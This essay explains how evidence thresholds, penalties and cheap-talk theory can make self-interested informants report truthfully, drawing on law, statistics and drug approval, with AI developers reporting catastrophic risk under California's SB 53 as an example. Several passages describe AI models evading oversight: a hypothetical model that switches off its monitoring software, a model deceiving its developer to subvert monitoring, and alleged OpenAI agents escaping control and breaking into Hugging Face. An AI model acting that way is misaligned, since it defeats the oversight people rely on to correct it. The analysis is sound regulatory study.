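# Eliciting truthful reports from self-interested parties through evidence thresholds

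## Reports from a party with a stake, and the two errors they can cause

Public authorities base many decisions on evidence that others collected. A medicines agency judges a drug from trials that the manufacturer ran, and a financial-crime unit learns of suspect payments from the bank whose customers made them. The party that holds the evidence, the informant, has a stake in what the decision-maker (a regulator, court or agency) does with it, and so may have a reason to report untruthfully. One way to counter this is to set an evidence threshold, the strength of evidence at which a stated consequence follows, such as a licence, a fine or a duty to report. Economists study such thresholds as part of mechanism design, statisticians as hypothesis testing and lawyers as the burden of proof. All three literatures are relevant to the question of when the choice of threshold can make honesty the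 informant's best option.

California, for example, requires large developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of those models. The requirement is in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, part of a law usually called SB 53, and the summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer runs the tests, interprets the results and writes the summary, and it has a stake in what the summary says. In November 2026 the state's administration proposed a power to immediately halt dangerous models, as UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state does not have this power at present, but a developer can already foresee that a frank summary might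 one day lead the state to halt its model.

Suppose the developer's staff find in a test that a model can sometimes switch off the software that monitors it. The summary can mislead the Office about this in several ways. The crudest is to state a falsehood, such as that the model has no such ability. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer can also withhold the finding, or report selectively, describing nine reassuring tests and leaving out the tenth, so that every sentence in the summary is true. It can falsify data, altering the test record so that even an accurate summary of it misleads. Or it can avoid making an assessment, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment" and a developer that never made one has nothing to summarise.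 The statute narrows this gap by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing risk from internal use, but each developer writes its own.

A lawsuit now before a San Francisco court partly concerns selective reporting. In July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has handed over only redacted messages about "select" incidents and refused to give details of the full set. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed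 27 incidents. No court has tested these claims. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep sharing information with the Attorney General. Someone who reads about only 27 incidents cannot tell whether the other fifty or so were trivial or worse. The complaint also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. A regulator cannot tell ignored signs from missed ones, because it receives no report in either case.

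### False alarms, misses and the rule for acting

A decision-maker who relies on reports from a party with a stake can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is acting against a sound product or party, such as refusing a safe drug or fining an honest reporter. A miss is failing to act against an unsound one. Statisticians and lawyers call these errors Type I and Type II, but the numbering differs between fields. Hazel's *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law* defines a Type I error as a mistaken finding of liability, which is a false alarm. In a drug trial, a Type I error is seeing an effect that does not exist, which leads to the approval of a useless drug and is therefore a miss.

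How strong must the evidence of danger be before the decision-maker should act? Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given everything the decision-maker knows. If it acts, it risks a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If it does not, it risks a miss with probability p. Acting is the cheaper course when

p × (cost of a miss) ≥ (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm),

and solving for p gives the rule: act when

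p ≥ (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Koppl (2018) credits a 1968 article by John Kaplan with the legal version of the rule, which is to convict if and only if the expected cost of acquittal exceeds its expected benefit. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, applies the same reasoning to licensing, drug approval and nuclear power plants. Even a small probability of disaster may justify refusing a nuclear plant an operating licence. The rule as written counts only the costs of mistakes. Adding the benefits of correct decisions would change the numbers but not the logic.

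Suppose the regulator loses 1 from a false alarm and 9 from a miss, in any unit. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The developer loses 1 in business from a false alarm and only 1 from a miss, because most of the harm from a miss falls on strangers. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The table shows the expected losses at three probabilities of danger.

| Probability of danger | Regulator: act / do not act | Developer: act / do not act | Who prefers action |
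|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.45 | 0.95 / 0.05 | Neither |
| 0.3 | 0.7 / 2.7 | 0.7 / 0.3 | Regulator only |
| 0.7 | 0.3 / 6.3 | 0.3 / 0.7 | Both |

When the evidence puts the danger below 0.1, the developer can tell the truth and keep its model in use. Above 0.5, it would itself want to stop. The developer and the regulator disagree only when the evidence puts the danger between 0.1 and 0.5, so this is where the developer is tempted to distort. A developer that knows the figure is 0.3 would like the regulator to believe it is below 0.1. It need not be malicious, because by its own standard the model should stay in use. A bare assurance of safety doesn't help much, since a developer at 0.3 has as much reason to give one as a developer at 0.05.

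The width of the band depends on how much of the harm the informant bears. If the developer bore half the harm from a miss, 4.5 instead of 1, its threshold would fall to 1/5.5, about 0.18, and most of the disagreement would disappear. If it bore almost none, its threshold would approach 1 and it would hardly ever want the regulator to act.

### Evidence, probability and standards of proof

The threshold of 0.1 applies to the posterior probability of danger, which is the probability after seeing the evidence. The evidence contributes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a dangerous model is than a safe one to produce this result. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger before the evidence, multiplied by this ratio, equal the odds after it.

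How strongly a result indicates harm depends only on its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which it turns up in harmful cases divided by the rate in harmless ones. In an example of Kaplow's, a result that turns up in 1 of 100 harmful cases and 1 of 1,000 harmless ones is rare, but its ratio of 10 makes it strong evidence of harm. A result that turns up in 1 of 5 harmful cases and 4 of 5 harmless ones has a ratio of 0.25, so it is evidence against harm.

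If 1 model in 50 is dangerous, the odds of danger start at 1 to 49. A threshold of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, so the regulator should act once a test result's likelihood ratio passes 49/9, about 5.4. The developer would want a ratio of 49 before the regulator acts. The band therefore covers test results with ratios between 5.4 and 49, which the developer would prefer the regulator not to see.

The starting odds also determine who has to produce the evidence. If 1 model in 5 is dangerous, the probability of danger starts at 0.2, so the regulator should refuse permission by default and the developer no longer benefits from staying silent. To bring the probability down to 0.1, the developer must produce evidence at least 2.25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

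Courts have used thresholds of this kind for centuries, mostly without numbers. In a trial, acting means finding against the defendant, so a false alarm is a wrongful conviction and a miss is a wrongful acquittal. The civil standard in the United States, preponderance of the evidence, requires that the claim be more likely true than not. This is a threshold of 0.5, which the formula gives only when the two errors are equally bad. The Supreme Court gave much the same reason in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), as Hazel recounts: in an ordinary dispute over money, the litigants should share the risk of error roughly equally. For criminal cases, Justice Harlan wrote in 1970 that convicting an innocent man is "far worse" than letting a guilty one go free. If it is nine times worse, the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt is 0.9, the figure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal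 Probabilism* derives. Blackstone's ratio, that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer, gives 10/11, or about 0.91, if one reads it as a ratio of how bad the two errors are. The intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, has a threshold of perhaps 0.75, which implies that a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. The regulator's threshold of 0.1 implies the reverse of the 0.9 criminal threshold, that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

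A threshold of 0.9 treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but it does not guarantee that wrongful acquittals will outnumber wrongful convictions nine to one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the mix of errors depends on the cases that come to court. If the evidence put the probability of guilt at exactly 0.95 for each of 100 defendants, a court using that threshold would convict them all, with about five wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals. Hazel finds that when one error is worse than the other, courts most often respond by raising the standard of proof, which is also the least reliable tool because jurors struggle to understand what the different standards mean. Whether judges should reason from how bad each error is at all remains in dispute. Günther (2026) argues in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*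 that they should.

### Truthful reporting and commitment

The cost-ratio rule assumes that the evidence does not depend on the threshold. But an informant who knows the threshold can shape the evidence to fall on the side they prefer, and then the threshold that minimises the cost of errors may differ from the one the rule gives.

Truthful reporting is optimal when, whatever the informant knows, an honest report leaves it at least as well off as any other report it could make, given how the decision-maker will respond. Economists call this truthfulness condition incentive compatibility. It concerns the informant's payoffs, not its character, and it must hold at 0.3 as well as at 0.05. Whether it holds also depends on which other reports are possible. An informant that can leave out a test but cannot forge one has fewer ways to gain from dishonesty than one that can do both.

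A developer's report depends on how it expects the regulator to respond, so a promise of restraint encourages frankness only if the developer believes it. Suppose the regulator promises to act only when the probability of danger reaches 0.5. If the developer trusts that promise and knows the probability is 0.3, it loses nothing by saying so. But once the regulator has the figure, keeping its promise carries an expected loss of 2.7, while breaking it carries a loss of only 0.7. A developer that foresees this will withhold the figure. The regulator therefore needs commitment, the ability to bind itself in advance to a rule it may later want to break. A statute can supply some commitment, and so can a court that holds an agency to its published policy. Keeping the promise adds 2 to the regulator's expected loss whenever the honest figure is 0.3, so the regulator should make the promise only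 if the frankness is worth more than that.

Formal models often use the order of events to represent a decision-maker's commitment to a threshold. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) assumes that the government first sets its enforcement effort, the sanction and the evidence threshold. Individuals then decide whether to act, and the tribunal applies the threshold as announced. Setting the threshold this early also changes conduct before there is anything to report, because it deters harmful acts and discourages some harmless ones.

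### Where the threshold sits

An approval threshold is the evidence an informant must supply to get a favourable decision, such as a licence to sell a drug. Whether seeking approval is profitable depends on three quantities: the informant's cost of seeking approval (C), its gain if approved (R), and the chance that an unfit product passes the test (α).

A penalty threshold is the evidence needed to find that a report was false or missing; in law it is the standard of proof. Here r is the informant's loss from reporting, a the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit exposes a concealer, f the chance that it wrongly condemns an honest party, and F the fine. Legislators can change several of these at once. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 added the exemption for reasonable statements in good faith and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1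 million. The first change makes it harder to establish a violation, and the second lowers F. The state must also provide a confidential channel for summaries of internal-use risk. This should lower r, because an honest developer reveals less to competitors and the press.

A reporting trigger is the set of facts, or the degree of suspicion, at which a duty to report begins. SB 53 requires notice of a "critical safety incident", and Mayer Brown (2025) lists what qualifies. One kind is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This deception counts only outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, so a developer whose model deceived the monitor in such a test would owe no incident notice on that ground. If the model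 did the same thing during ordinary work, the developer would have to judge whether the added risk from its own product was "material".

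## What a biased informant can credibly say without proof

Suppose a developer gives the regulator its own estimate of the danger but no test records that anyone could check. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because it affects the developer's gain or loss only through what the regulator does next. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from the other main branch of the theory, which deals with evidence that an informant can withhold but not forge.

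*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk from a party with a stake can still carry information, but only as a range, not an exact figure. Suppose a regulator can restrict a model to any degree from 0 (no limits) to 1 (a complete halt) and wants the degree to equal the probability of danger, while the developer always wants it 0.1 lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer that knows the probability is 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would learn to add 0.1 to every report, the developer would then report 0.3, and the reports would soon carry no information.

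Now suppose the developer must choose between two statements, "0.7 or less" and "above 0.7", and every probability of danger is equally likely beforehand. The regulator sets the restriction at the middle of the stated range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. A developer at exactly 0.7 would like a restriction of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. A developer at 0.75 would like 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it admits to the higher range. It would like to understate the danger a little, but the lower statement would reduce the restriction much further than it wants.

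The boundaries between ranges all come from this condition, that an informant on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring statements. In this example it makes each range wider than the next more dangerous one by four times the bias. The number of ranges can be at most the largest whole number N for which

2 × N × (N − 1) × bias < 1.

At a bias of 0.25 or more, there is only one range, which conveys nothing. A bias of 0.1 allows two ranges, and a bias of 0.02 allows five: 0–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–0.84, 0.84–0.96 and 0.96–1. The developer is most precise about the worst news and vaguest about the best. Smith, in the lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk*, finds the same pattern in a firm's statements to investors, and compares the vague range to a manager's statement that a project is "going well", with no details.

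The parties may still fail to communicate, because there is always another equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its own conduct) where the regulator ignores the developer and the developer has no reason to say anything meaningful. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges if they chose before the developer learned the danger. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that equilibria made of ranges exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

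Cheap talk is also credible only when informants who know different things want different decisions. Sobel (2007), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, notes that this rules out cheap talk about quality, because every seller wants buyers to think that quality is high. Similarly, a developer that wants its model used no matter how dangerous it is cannot say anything credible about that model's danger. It may still be able to say credibly which of two models is more dangerous. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that an expert whose preferences do not depend on the facts can make credible comparative statements on several matters at once. If the developer says that model A is more dangerous than model B, it invites more restriction on A and less on B, so it has no general reason to lie about the order.

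### When the decision is yes or no

Many regulators have only two options, to leave a model in use or to stop it. *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen, 2001) studies committees whose members each hold private data and weigh the two possible errors in such a choice differently. The members would agree if they knew the truth, and disagree only while it is uncertain. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) describes parties like these as having different "thresholds of doubt". According to the 2000 version of Li and colleagues' paper, when preferences differ, no member's report ever reveals to the others exactly what that member knows. Instead, members use votes to sort their data into ordered ranks, which lose detail but limit how much a member can exaggerate.

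The same logic applies to a single developer reporting to a regulator. The developer's threshold is still 0.5, and the probability of danger is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. We compare the earlier strict regulator, whose threshold is 0.1, with a moderate one whose threshold is 0.3.

The developer will truthfully report "safe" when the danger is below 0.5, its own threshold, and "dangerous" when it is above. If the moderate regulator instead asked for an exact figure and acted on anything above 0.3, the developer would report a danger of 0.4 as 0.29. Asking whether the danger is above or below 0.3 fails for the same reason, since the developer would answer "below" whenever the danger was between 0.3 and 0.5.

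"Safe" then covers everything from 0 to 0.5, with an average danger of 0.25. This is below the moderate regulator's threshold, so that regulator leaves the model in use. "Dangerous" means an average of 0.75, so the moderate regulator stops the model. The strict regulator stops the model whichever report it receives, because even 0.25 is above its threshold of 0.1. When the danger is spread evenly, a regulator can rely on "safe" only if its threshold is at least half the developer's.

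To measure the report's value, suppose the moderate regulator loses 0.3 from a false alarm and 0.7 from a miss, which gives the threshold of 0.3. Without a report, the average danger is 0.5, so the regulator's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.150 if it acts and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.350 if it doesn't. It therefore acts. With the report, half of all models are called "safe", with an expected loss from misses of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 each, and half are called "dangerous", with an expected loss from false alarms of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 each. The average loss is 0.125. If the regulator knew each model's exact danger, it would act only above 0.3 and lose 0.105 on average. The table compares these losses with those of the strict regulator, which loses 0.1 from a false alarm and 0.9 from a miss.

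| Regulator | No report | Following the two-way report | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (threshold 0.3) | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| Strict (threshold 0.1) | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.045 |

The two-way report gives the moderate regulator a little over half of what full information would be worth. The remaining 0.020 comes entirely from models with a danger between 0.3 and 0.5, which a fully informed regulator would stop. The strict regulator would more than double its loss by following the report, so it is right to ignore the report. But if the developer knows that its model's danger is only 0.05, both sides would prefer to keep the model in use, and the regulator still stops it because the developer can't credibly communicate that the danger is so low.

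Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, prove a general version of this result for a single biased adviser. One of their examples is a loan officer, typically rewarded for completed loans, who sends mortgage applications to the bank's underwriters. When the underwriters would refuse by default, they follow the officer's advice if the bias is small and ignore it if the bias is large. Allowing more than two messages does not change the outcome.

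Garfagnini and colleagues also show that following such advice has the same result as letting the adviser decide. The moderate regulator stops exactly the models that the developer would have stopped, which is half of them, whereas with full information it would stop 70%. A graduated restriction avoids this distortion on average. With a bias of 0.1 and two ranges, the average restriction is still 0.5, as the regulator would want, and the bias only makes the report less detailed. The regulator's average squared error is 0.083 without a report and 0.031 with one. Letting the developer choose the restriction would reduce the error to 0.010, so the regulator would do better to delegate. Garfagnini and colleagues credit earlier work by Ottaviani and by Dessein with the finding that delegation is better when the bias is small.

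The regulator's default also matters. Both regulators so far would stop a model they knew nothing about. If only 1 model in 50 is dangerous, even the strict regulator leaves models in use by default. It can then always act on a report of "dangerous", because the developer needs stronger evidence to call a model dangerous than the regulator needs to stop it. A report of "safe" changes nothing, and models with a danger between 0.1 and 0.5 stay in use.

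A strict regulator that stops models by default can still use a report of "safe" if it has some evidence of its own. After that report the odds of danger are 1 to 3, and the regulator needs odds of 1 to 9. If the developer doesn't know about the regulator's test, a reassuring result is enough when it is three times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A developer that knows about the test will realize that its report matters only when the result is reassuring, since otherwise the regulator stops the model anyway, so it will report "safe" in worse cases too. The result then has to be seven times as likely from a safe model, because the developer reports "safe" up to a danger of 0.875, which means average odds of 7 to 9, and the test has to bring these down to 1 to 9. With no report at all, the result would have to be nine times as likely, so the developer's report only slightly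 reduces the testing the regulator needs.

### Changing the informant's error costs

The strict regulator ignores "safe" because the developer's threshold is too far from its own. A penalty can bring the two closer by raising the developer's loss from a miss. So far, the developer loses 1 from either error. Suppose it also faces a penalty of 8 whenever it reported "safe" and the model turns out to be dangerous. Its loss from a miss rises to 9, and its threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. It now reports "safe" only when the strict regulator would agree, and the regulator's loss falls from 0.050 to 0.045, the same as with full information. The regulator still doesn't learn the exact danger, but its yes-or-no decision depends only on whether the danger is above or below 0.1.

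If some wrong reports escape notice, the penalty has to rise to make up for them. The developer's threshold becomes

(own cost of a false alarm) / (own cost of a false alarm + own cost of a miss + chance of discovery × penalty).

If the regulator detects only half of the wrong reports, the penalty must be 16 to have the same effect as a penalty of 8 imposed on every wrong report.

The regulator does not have to set the penalty exactly right. It can rely on a report of "safe" once the developer's threshold is 0.2 or lower, and an expected penalty of 3 is enough for that. Suppose the regulator sets a penalty of 8, expecting to discover every wrong report, but discovers only half. The developer's threshold is then about 0.17 and the regulator's loss is 0.047. If the regulator sets a penalty of 16 and discovers every wrong report, the threshold is about 0.06 and the loss is 0.046. Both losses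 are close to the ideal of 0.045.

This penalty applies whenever a report of "safe" turns out to be wrong, even an honest one, so the regulator never has to prove what the developer knew. A developer that truthfully reports "safe" when the probability of danger is 0.05 pays the penalty in 1 case out of 20. Including the developer's own loss from a miss, its expected loss is 0.45 if it reports "safe" and 0.95 if it reports "dangerous", so it still does better by being honest.

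In principle, a subsidy could have the same effect. If the regulator refunded eight-ninths of the developer's loss each time it stopped a safe model, the developer's threshold would also be 0.1. But the regulator would then have to find out which of the stopped models were safe, and it would have little chance of doing so while they were out of use. It would be more likely to find out that a model left in use was dangerous.

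Penalties for misleading statements can also fail for reasons that this arithmetic leaves out. Smith notes that the threat of lawsuits makes it costly for firms to mislead investors, but that plaintiffs have to prove that they acted on the statement and lost money. Investors who see through a firm's optimism do not act on it, so they cannot sue over it. Liability insurance, which Smith describes as very common, may weaken the threat further, because an insured developer would keep its threshold close to 0.5 unless the insurer charged it for the risk. Similarly, the developer is never fined for a wrong "safe" as long as the strict regulator stops every model, because there are no misses. The regulator has to start relying on reports before the penalty can make them reliable, and the developer has to expect it to do so.

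A second audience can change the informant's incentives without any fine. Smith describes a 1994 model by Gigler of a firm that wants investors to believe demand for its product is high and a competitor to believe it is low. The firm can't credibly tell either of them anything in private. When it speaks to both in public, exaggerating demand to please investors also encourages the competitor to produce more, so the firm can credibly report which range demand falls in.

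### How much people lie

The theory so far assumes that informants lie whenever lying benefits them. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experimental studies and found that people lie much less than this assumption predicts. In a typical experiment, someone rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher one. The experimenters can't check any single report, but they know how often each number should come up, so they can measure how much a group lies as a whole.

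The data cover 44,390 people in 47 countries. When the highest report pays $1, honest reporting earns about 50 cents on average and lying as much as possible earns the full dollar. Abeler and colleagues calculate that people take home about 62 cents, so they give up roughly three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. Raising the amount at stake from a few cents to $50 made little difference. Many of those who lie seem to hold back, because people report the second-highest number on a die more often than it would come up by chance, although the highest would pay more.

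This much honesty would not be enough for the strict regulator. Suppose it asks whether the danger is below 0.1, and three-quarters of developers always answer truthfully while the rest say "below" whenever the danger is under 0.5. The average danger when a developer says "below" is then 0.175, and about 94% of developers would have to be truthful to bring it down to 0.1. With three-quarters truthful, a moderate regulator that asks whether the danger is below 0.3 would still see its loss fall from 0.125 to 0.110.

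Another possibility is that every developer dislikes lying to the same degree. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, shows that as the penalty for misreporting shrinks toward zero, the results approach those of pure cheap talk. The effect of the dislike therefore depends on its size relative to the stake. In the example, a developer whose model has a danger of 0.2 gains 0.6 by falsely claiming to be below 0.1, because its expected loss falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The strict regulator can rely on the answer only if the dislike of lying outweighs that gain. If a false alarm would cost the developer $100 million, lying would have to feel as bad as losing $60 million. An experiment with $50 at stake cannot show whether anyone at a firm feels that strongly.

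The experiments differ from corporate reporting in more than the stakes. Abeler and colleagues deliberately left out audits and any recipient who acts on the report, to isolate people's motives. Their subjects reported a number they had just seen, whereas a developer's estimate of danger is a judgement, and people can shade a judgement without feeling they have lied. A company's report also passes through many people. Managers can choose who writes it, and several employees may each soften a sentence without any of them telling an outright lie. But a single employee who refuses to go along may be enough to stop or expose a false report. The experiments tested neither possibility, so although they are good evidence that many individuals resist lying, they are weak evidence about what a firm will report.

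Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Subjects exaggerated less when the experimenters could see the true result, even though lying carried no penalty. In another test, people drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws paid the high amount. The share who lied to get it was almost 30 percentage points larger when high draws were common, presumably because a false claim then looked less suspicious. If the same holds for people who write safety reports, they will be most tempted to write a false "safe" when most models are safe.

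## Setting the approval threshold so that the unfit do not apply

When a company has to pay for a trial before applying for approval, its application is costly, unlike cheap talk. A company that expects its product to fail has less reason to pay than one that expects it to pass, so the decision to apply is a report on the product. The regulator can set the approval threshold so that this report is truthful.

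Suppose a company knows that its drug doesn't work. A trial costs C, approval is worth R before subtracting that cost, and a drug that doesn't work passes with probability α. Applying brings in α × R on average, so the company has nothing to gain from it if

α × R ≤ C.

A company with an effective drug passes more often. Statisticians call its chance of passing the power of the test, and the company applies if power × R is greater than C. When both conditions hold, only effective drugs reach the regulator. Tetenov (2016) showed in *An economic theory of statistical testing* that a regulator can screen out unfit applicants by committing to a test with α set at C/R. Approving an unfit product is a miss, but research on approval tests calls it a "false positive".

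### A $10 million trial

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give an example in which a trial costs $10 million. An ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to take in $5 million, which is less than the trial costs, so it does not apply and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect to take in $50 million, so it applies, and the same test no longer keeps ineffective drugs out.

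Now suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and all of them enter trials. On average, one ineffective drug passes for every 0.8 effective ones, so 1/1.8, or about 56%, of approved drugs don't work. Lowering α to 0.5% restores the deterrent, because an ineffective drug then brings in only $5 million on average, half the cost of the trial.

A stricter test also rejects more of the effective drugs. Bates and colleagues leave this out of their example, but it is easy to estimate if the trial stays the same size and its result follows a normal distribution. The table assumes that approval is worth $1 billion.

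| α | Expected profit from an ineffective drug | Effective drugs that pass | Approved drugs that do not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$40 million | 80% | 56% |
| 1.1% | +$1 million | 58% | 28% |
| 1% | 0 | 56% | 0% |
| 0.5% | −$5 million | 46% | 0% |

C/R is 1% in this example. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.5% rejects another tenth of the effective drugs and deters no additional applicants. Raising it slightly above 1% brings in applications for every ineffective drug at once, because their owners all face the same costs and the same gain. A regulator that knows C and R only roughly may therefore want to set the threshold somewhat below its estimate of C/R, even though this means rejecting more effective drugs.

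Another option is to keep α at 5% and charge a $40 million application fee. This raises C to $50 million, so an ineffective drug again only breaks even, and 80% of effective drugs still pass. But a small company might not be able to afford the fee. Tetenov (2017) points out in the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* that governments already adjust both C and R. The US Orphan Drug Act tried to lower C and raise R for drugs that treat rare conditions. That draws in effective drugs that would otherwise not be worth testing, but it also lowers C/R, the highest α that still deters ineffective ones.

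### The test as a deterrent

The usual textbook justification for a 5% test is that approving a bad product is 19 times as bad as refusing a good one. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, doubts that this explains why so many fields use the same figure. The justification also treats approving a slightly harmful product as just as bad as approving a very harmful one. If larger mistakes count for more, the factor needed to justify a 5% test rises from 19 to 102. Tetenov instead proposes that the test exists mainly to influence who applies. The applicant already knows whether the product is good, and the test gives it a reason to act on that knowledge.

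This is why a regulator might limit α before considering anything else. Tetenov argues that the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited, since anyone could come up with thousands of useless school reforms. If testing bad ideas were profitable, the regulator could face any number of them. If α is below C/R, nobody submits a bad idea, and the regulator never expects to lose from its rule, whatever the share of bad ideas. The regulator can't easily estimate that share, because the people it deters never appear in its records.

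The threshold deters companies with ineffective drugs only if the regulator commits to enforcing it. If only companies with effective drugs apply, applying shows that a drug works, even if its trial fails. The regulator would then prefer to approve the drug despite the failed trial. But if companies expect it to do so, those with ineffective drugs will apply too, and applying will no longer show that a drug works.

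For real drugs, Tetenov takes the average cost of a Phase III trial, the last stage before approval, as $119.2 million and the average profit from an approved drug as $802 million. The ratio of cost to profit is 14.9%, so a 5% test would be more than strict enough for an average drug. Drugs in the top tenth by sales sell 5.5 times as much as the average, which lowers the ratio to 2.7%, so a single 5% test would be too lenient for them.

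Bates and colleagues assume a cheaper trial, costing $50 million, because a company hoping to get a useless drug approved by chance would choose a small one. They compare three simplified versions of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table shows a company's expected gain from submitting a placebo, depending on the profit if the FDA approved it.

| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | $1 billion profit | $10 billion profit | $100 billion profit |
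|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials must succeed | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial must succeed at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials must succeed | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The FDA normally requires stronger evidence than the last rule does, but it approved the drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial. Some proposals would relax the standard to between 1% and 30%, depending on the type of drug. Bates and colleagues worry about these proposals because the analysis behind them assumes that companies would keep submitting the same drugs.

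These figures probably overstate the temptation. As Bates and colleagues acknowledge, a company that sold an ineffective drug could face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and insurers might refuse to pay much for the drug. These risks lower R for an ineffective drug, which is the R that matters for deterrence. Running more trials doesn't help such a company if it pays C for each one, but Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that the threshold should be stricter where extra tests add little to the cost.

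### Payoffs that rise with the evidence

A regulator can also grant partial approval. Bates and colleagues consider licences that cap the profit a company may earn, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. Such a licence deters unfit applicants if it is worth no more than C to them on average.

Bates and colleagues build these licences from e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that the regulator calculates from the trial result by a rule fixed in advance. Its average must be at most 1 when the product is unfit, so a high e-value is strong evidence that the product is fit. One example is the likelihood ratio comparing an effective drug with an ineffective one. If the cap is C times an e-value, an unfit product earns at most C on average. Bates and colleagues show that every licence that deters the unfit has this form.

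Suppose a $10 million trial can have three results.

| Result | Probability if ineffective | Probability if effective | Likelihood ratio | Cap on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | $2.2 million |
| Moderate | 9% | 30% | 3.3 | $33 million |
| Strong | 1% | 50% | 50 | $500 million |

On average, an ineffective drug earns $2 million from weak results, $3 million from moderate ones and $5 million from strong ones, for a total of $10 million, exactly the cost of the trial. An effective drug earns about $260 million if its market is large enough to reach the caps.

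The regulator can also let each company propose its own licence and check only that an ineffective drug would earn no more than $10 million from it on average. A company whose drug could earn $100 million would ask for the full amount after a moderate or strong result, which an ineffective drug gets 10% of the time. A company whose drug could earn $1 billion would ask for the full amount only after a strong result, which an ineffective drug gets 1% of the time. Each company thus sets α equal to its own C/R, and the regulator doesn't need to know R. Bates and colleagues prove that a company seeking the highest expected profit will generally choose an all-or-nothing test of this kind.

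They also prove that a regulator that doesn't know how many applicants are unfit can be sure of avoiding an expected loss only if it offers only licences that deter the unfit. Offering every such licence attracts the largest number of fit applicants. The evidence can also come in stages. A company can pay to test a first group of patients, look at the results, and then decide whether to pay to test more.

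A practical difficulty is that the regulator must be able to cap profits, which the FDA does not do. Bates and colleagues reply that the cap need not reduce the profits of a fit product. The e-values from successive patients multiply, so the cap exceeds anything an effective drug could earn if the trial is large enough.

### The cost of strictness

A regulator that fears an unlimited supply of unfit products should aim to keep every one of them out. Tetenov shows that a regulator with a definite estimate of how good the proposals are should accept somewhat weaker evidence. Some makers of slightly harmful products will then apply, and a few of those products will be approved, but they do little damage, and every good product has a better chance of approval. As the regulator's estimate of the share of bad proposals approaches 100%, its best threshold approaches the one that deters every unfit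 product.

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, weigh both errors directly. They count an effective drug as wrongly refused even if its company never applies, since patients go without it either way. In their model, a company knows how effective its drug is compared with existing treatment. It chooses how many patients to enrol, and pays a fixed cost plus a sum for each one. The regulator approves the drug if the trial's p-value is at or below a threshold. The p-value is the probability that a drug no better than the existing treatment would do at least as well in the trial.

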